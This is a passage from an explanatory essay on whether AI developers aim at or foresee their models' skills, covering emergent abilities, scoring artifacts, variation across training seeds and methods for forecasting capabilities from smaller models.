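Anthropic's account may well be right, but a company has reasons to prefer it. A developer seems less reckless if a dangerous skill was a by-product, and its model seems more intelligent if it acquired skills without being taught them. Even an honest developer could be wrong about what its data contain, as the Google executive seems to have been about Bengali.

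A direct test would be to remove everything related to security from the training data and tasks, retrain the model, and measure how much of the skill remained. Li and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they removed all games with a particular opening from Othello-GPT's training data. Doing this with a leading language model would be extremely expensive, and GPT-2's French shows how hard it is to remove a subject completely.

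Mathematics differs because developers openly train for it. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero directly for right answers to maths problems. But targeting a skill does not make every result predictable. In a fixed-budget test by Epoch AI, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, and it might have solved more with a larger budget. Nobody could have trained the model on those solutions, because nobody knew them.

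The cases differ on both questions:

| Skill | Did the developers aim at it? | Did people foresee it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging sentiment (2017) | partly, through the choice of text | the skill, but not the single unit |
| Translation in GPT-2 (2019) | no, they filtered out most of the foreign text | no |
| Learning from examples in GPT-3 (2020) | not directly | the general trend, but not the details |
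| Translating Bengali in PaLM (2023) | no, according to Google | earlier models made it likely |
| Cybersecurity in Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | not explicitly, according to Anthropic | the direction, but probably not the size of the jump |
| Mathematics in GPT-6 Astra (2026) | yes | the skill, but not which open problems it would solve |

GPT-2's ability to translate is the only clear case of a skill that developers neither aimed at nor foresaw, and GPT-2 translated poorly. The cybersecurity case matters more in practice, but there is weaker evidence that developers did not aim at that skill.

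### Emergent abilities

The table concerns individual skills, but researchers have also asked whether new skills follow a predictable pattern as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) recounts that the examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On each task, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, and then their scores rose quickly.

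Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that a dangerous ability might appear in the same way, with little warning from smaller models. Abilities that developers aim for can also be hard to predict. Developers who want a model to do arithmetic, for example, may not know how large it must be to succeed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Many of the tests count an answer as right only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then the tenth power of the accuracy per token:

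| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If larger models gradually become more accurate per token, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily. But the share of fully correct answers stays close to zero for a long time, then climbs from 11 to 90 percent while accuracy per token only rises from 0.8 to 0.99. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions and seem to have no ability.

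Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family to test whether sharp jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by scoring them more strictly.

The UK results for Mythos Preview show a similar effect. The average number of completed steps rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, which looks like solid but gradual progress. On the same test, completed attacks rose from none to 3 in 10, which looks like a new ability.

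A sudden jump on a strict metric still matters when a smoother metric shows gradual progress. An organisation under attack cares whether the attacker gets all the way through, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The smoother metric is mainly useful for forecasting, because it can show progress before the strict metric moves. But forecasters need to know which smooth metric to follow and how it relates to the result they care about.

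### Success and failure across seeds

Better metrics do not remove every jump either. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, 8 percent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps stayed emergent, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). Zhao and colleagues propose an explanation based on chance. Before training, a program uses a number called a *seed* to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train only one network of each size, so they do not see how much the result depends on the seed.

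In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they had the networks write the answer backwards and gave them hints about which digits belonged together. They trained networks of each size from 200 seeds.

At many sizes, the networks fell into one group that had learned to add the longer numbers fairly well and another that almost always failed. Larger networks succeeded more often, and the successful ones performed better. Both changes were fairly gradual, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have seen this abrupt change and taken it for a threshold.

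For example, suppose that 20 percent of networks succeed at a small size, 50 percent at a medium size and 80 percent at a large size, and that successful networks score 90 while the others score zero. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 45 to 72. But someone who trains one network of each size might get 0, 0 and 90, and conclude that only the large size can learn the task. Someone else might get 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the medium size is large enough.

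Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups. They measured the network's loss on whichever digit of the answer it predicted worst, instead of counting exact answers. This loss changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, so the groups should have merged if they came only from the scoring. They remained separate. So although the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues explains many apparent jumps, some networks really have learned a procedure that others of the same size have not.

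The real threshold was also much smaller than one would infer from most single runs. Transformers first succeeded with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer. One-layer networks never succeeded, however wide they were, although they perfectly added numbers of the lengths they were trained on. A general strategy can therefore require a minimum size that isn't enough to make it likely. Chance played a similar role in the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

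Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took a Qwen model with 500 million weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, most of the models scored near zero. When it made up 10 percent, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, which is the score for guessing among four options. When it made up more than 20 percent, all of them scored about 25 percent or higher. A model with 1.5 billion weights did so consistently when the MMLU share was only 10 percent.

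The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. But this experiment is less impressive than the addition experiment, because many of the failures were in answering in the multiple-choice format, and the models had already learned a great deal before the researchers reset part of them. It shows that chance can affect whether a model acquires a simple skill, but it doesn't show how much a leading model's more complex skills vary.

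A third experiment tested which rule a network learns when two rules fit the same examples. The networks turned statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb would instead begin with "Can". None of the question examples in training distinguished the two rules, although other sentences in the data could favour one of them.

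With three layers, most networks got about 70 percent of the test questions right, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they always used the wrong rule. The larger networks were better at learning a consistent rule, but the seed still affected which one they learned. Greater size therefore doesn't necessarily make a network more general, because a network can follow a shallow rule perfectly.

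### Forecasting from small models

Developers can predict a large model's loss fairly well from smaller ones. A common formula for the loss after pretraining is

loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other numbers come from fitting the formula to small models. If *a* is 0.3, for example, ten times as many weights halve the second term. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this works even for models with as few as 4 million weights, but only if researchers tune the training settings very thoroughly. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable pattern. With 64 they saw it clearly, though the forecasts were imprecise, and with 256 they got an accurate formula.

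Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 8 percent of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28 percent for one with 134 million. A badly tuned small model can therefore make a larger model's improvement look bigger than it is. Small errors in the fitted formula also grow when researchers extend it to much larger models.

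Particular skills are harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which performance improved in a regular way on as few as 39 percent of tasks as models grew. On other tasks, performance jumped, fell, or fell before it rose. More suitable metrics reduced this irregularity but did not eliminate it.

One response is to predict the loss first and then work out which skills go with it. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even with different architectures, if they were pretrained on the same data. Researchers can use this to compare designs with few resources. But they cannot use it to predict which capabilities a new, lower loss will bring, and it provides little evidence about models trained on different data or changed by reinforcement learning.

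It also seems to conflict with the results on seeds. Zhao and colleagues found that their partly reset models had similar training losses, but their MMLU scores fell into separate groups. The findings could both be true if loss predicts a model's average ability across many tasks but not whether it has just acquired a particular skill. When a skill is dangerous, predicting whether a model has acquired it matters more than predicting the model's average ability.

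Model size is an even less reliable guide than loss. Steele and Katz ran a small test in which models had to combine facts from different parts of a set of documents. LLaMA-3, with 8 billion weights, solved 5 of 15 problems, while the older LLaMA-2, with 13 billion, solved 1. They also estimated that ability on such tasks might rise sharply at about 50 billion weights, but they call this estimate highly speculative. It depended on one outside result, and none of the models in their experiments used more than 13 billion weights at a time.

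Some forecasts of particular skills have succeeded. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's results on part of a programming test by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It used a smooth measure, the average logarithm of the success rate, instead of a count of solved problems. If the argument about metrics is right, forecasts of this kind should work.

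Fine-tuning can also give early warning of new skills. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained models directly on tasks they still failed. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at smaller sizes than ordinary models did. The researchers used the size of this shift to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases, their predictions were accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range helps a developer plan the next model, but it does not extend several generations ahead.

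The result may also explain why some abilities seem to appear only in large models. A small model may be able to learn a skill but see too few examples of it in ordinary text. If so, changing the data could let the small model learn it, and the model size at which a skill appears might differ between datasets.

All these methods need a test for the skill, so researchers can't apply them to a skill that nobody has thought of. They could fine-tune a small model to attack software because they already worried about that ability. Broad collections of tests help researchers find unforeseen skills, and so does looking inside the network, which is how Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit. But neither approach guarantees that researchers will notice every important skill before a model is in use.

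In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This suggests that experts tend to expect the skills they foresee to arrive later than they do. It does not show that experts failed to imagine those skills, because the finding concerns the speed of progress on tests that already exist.
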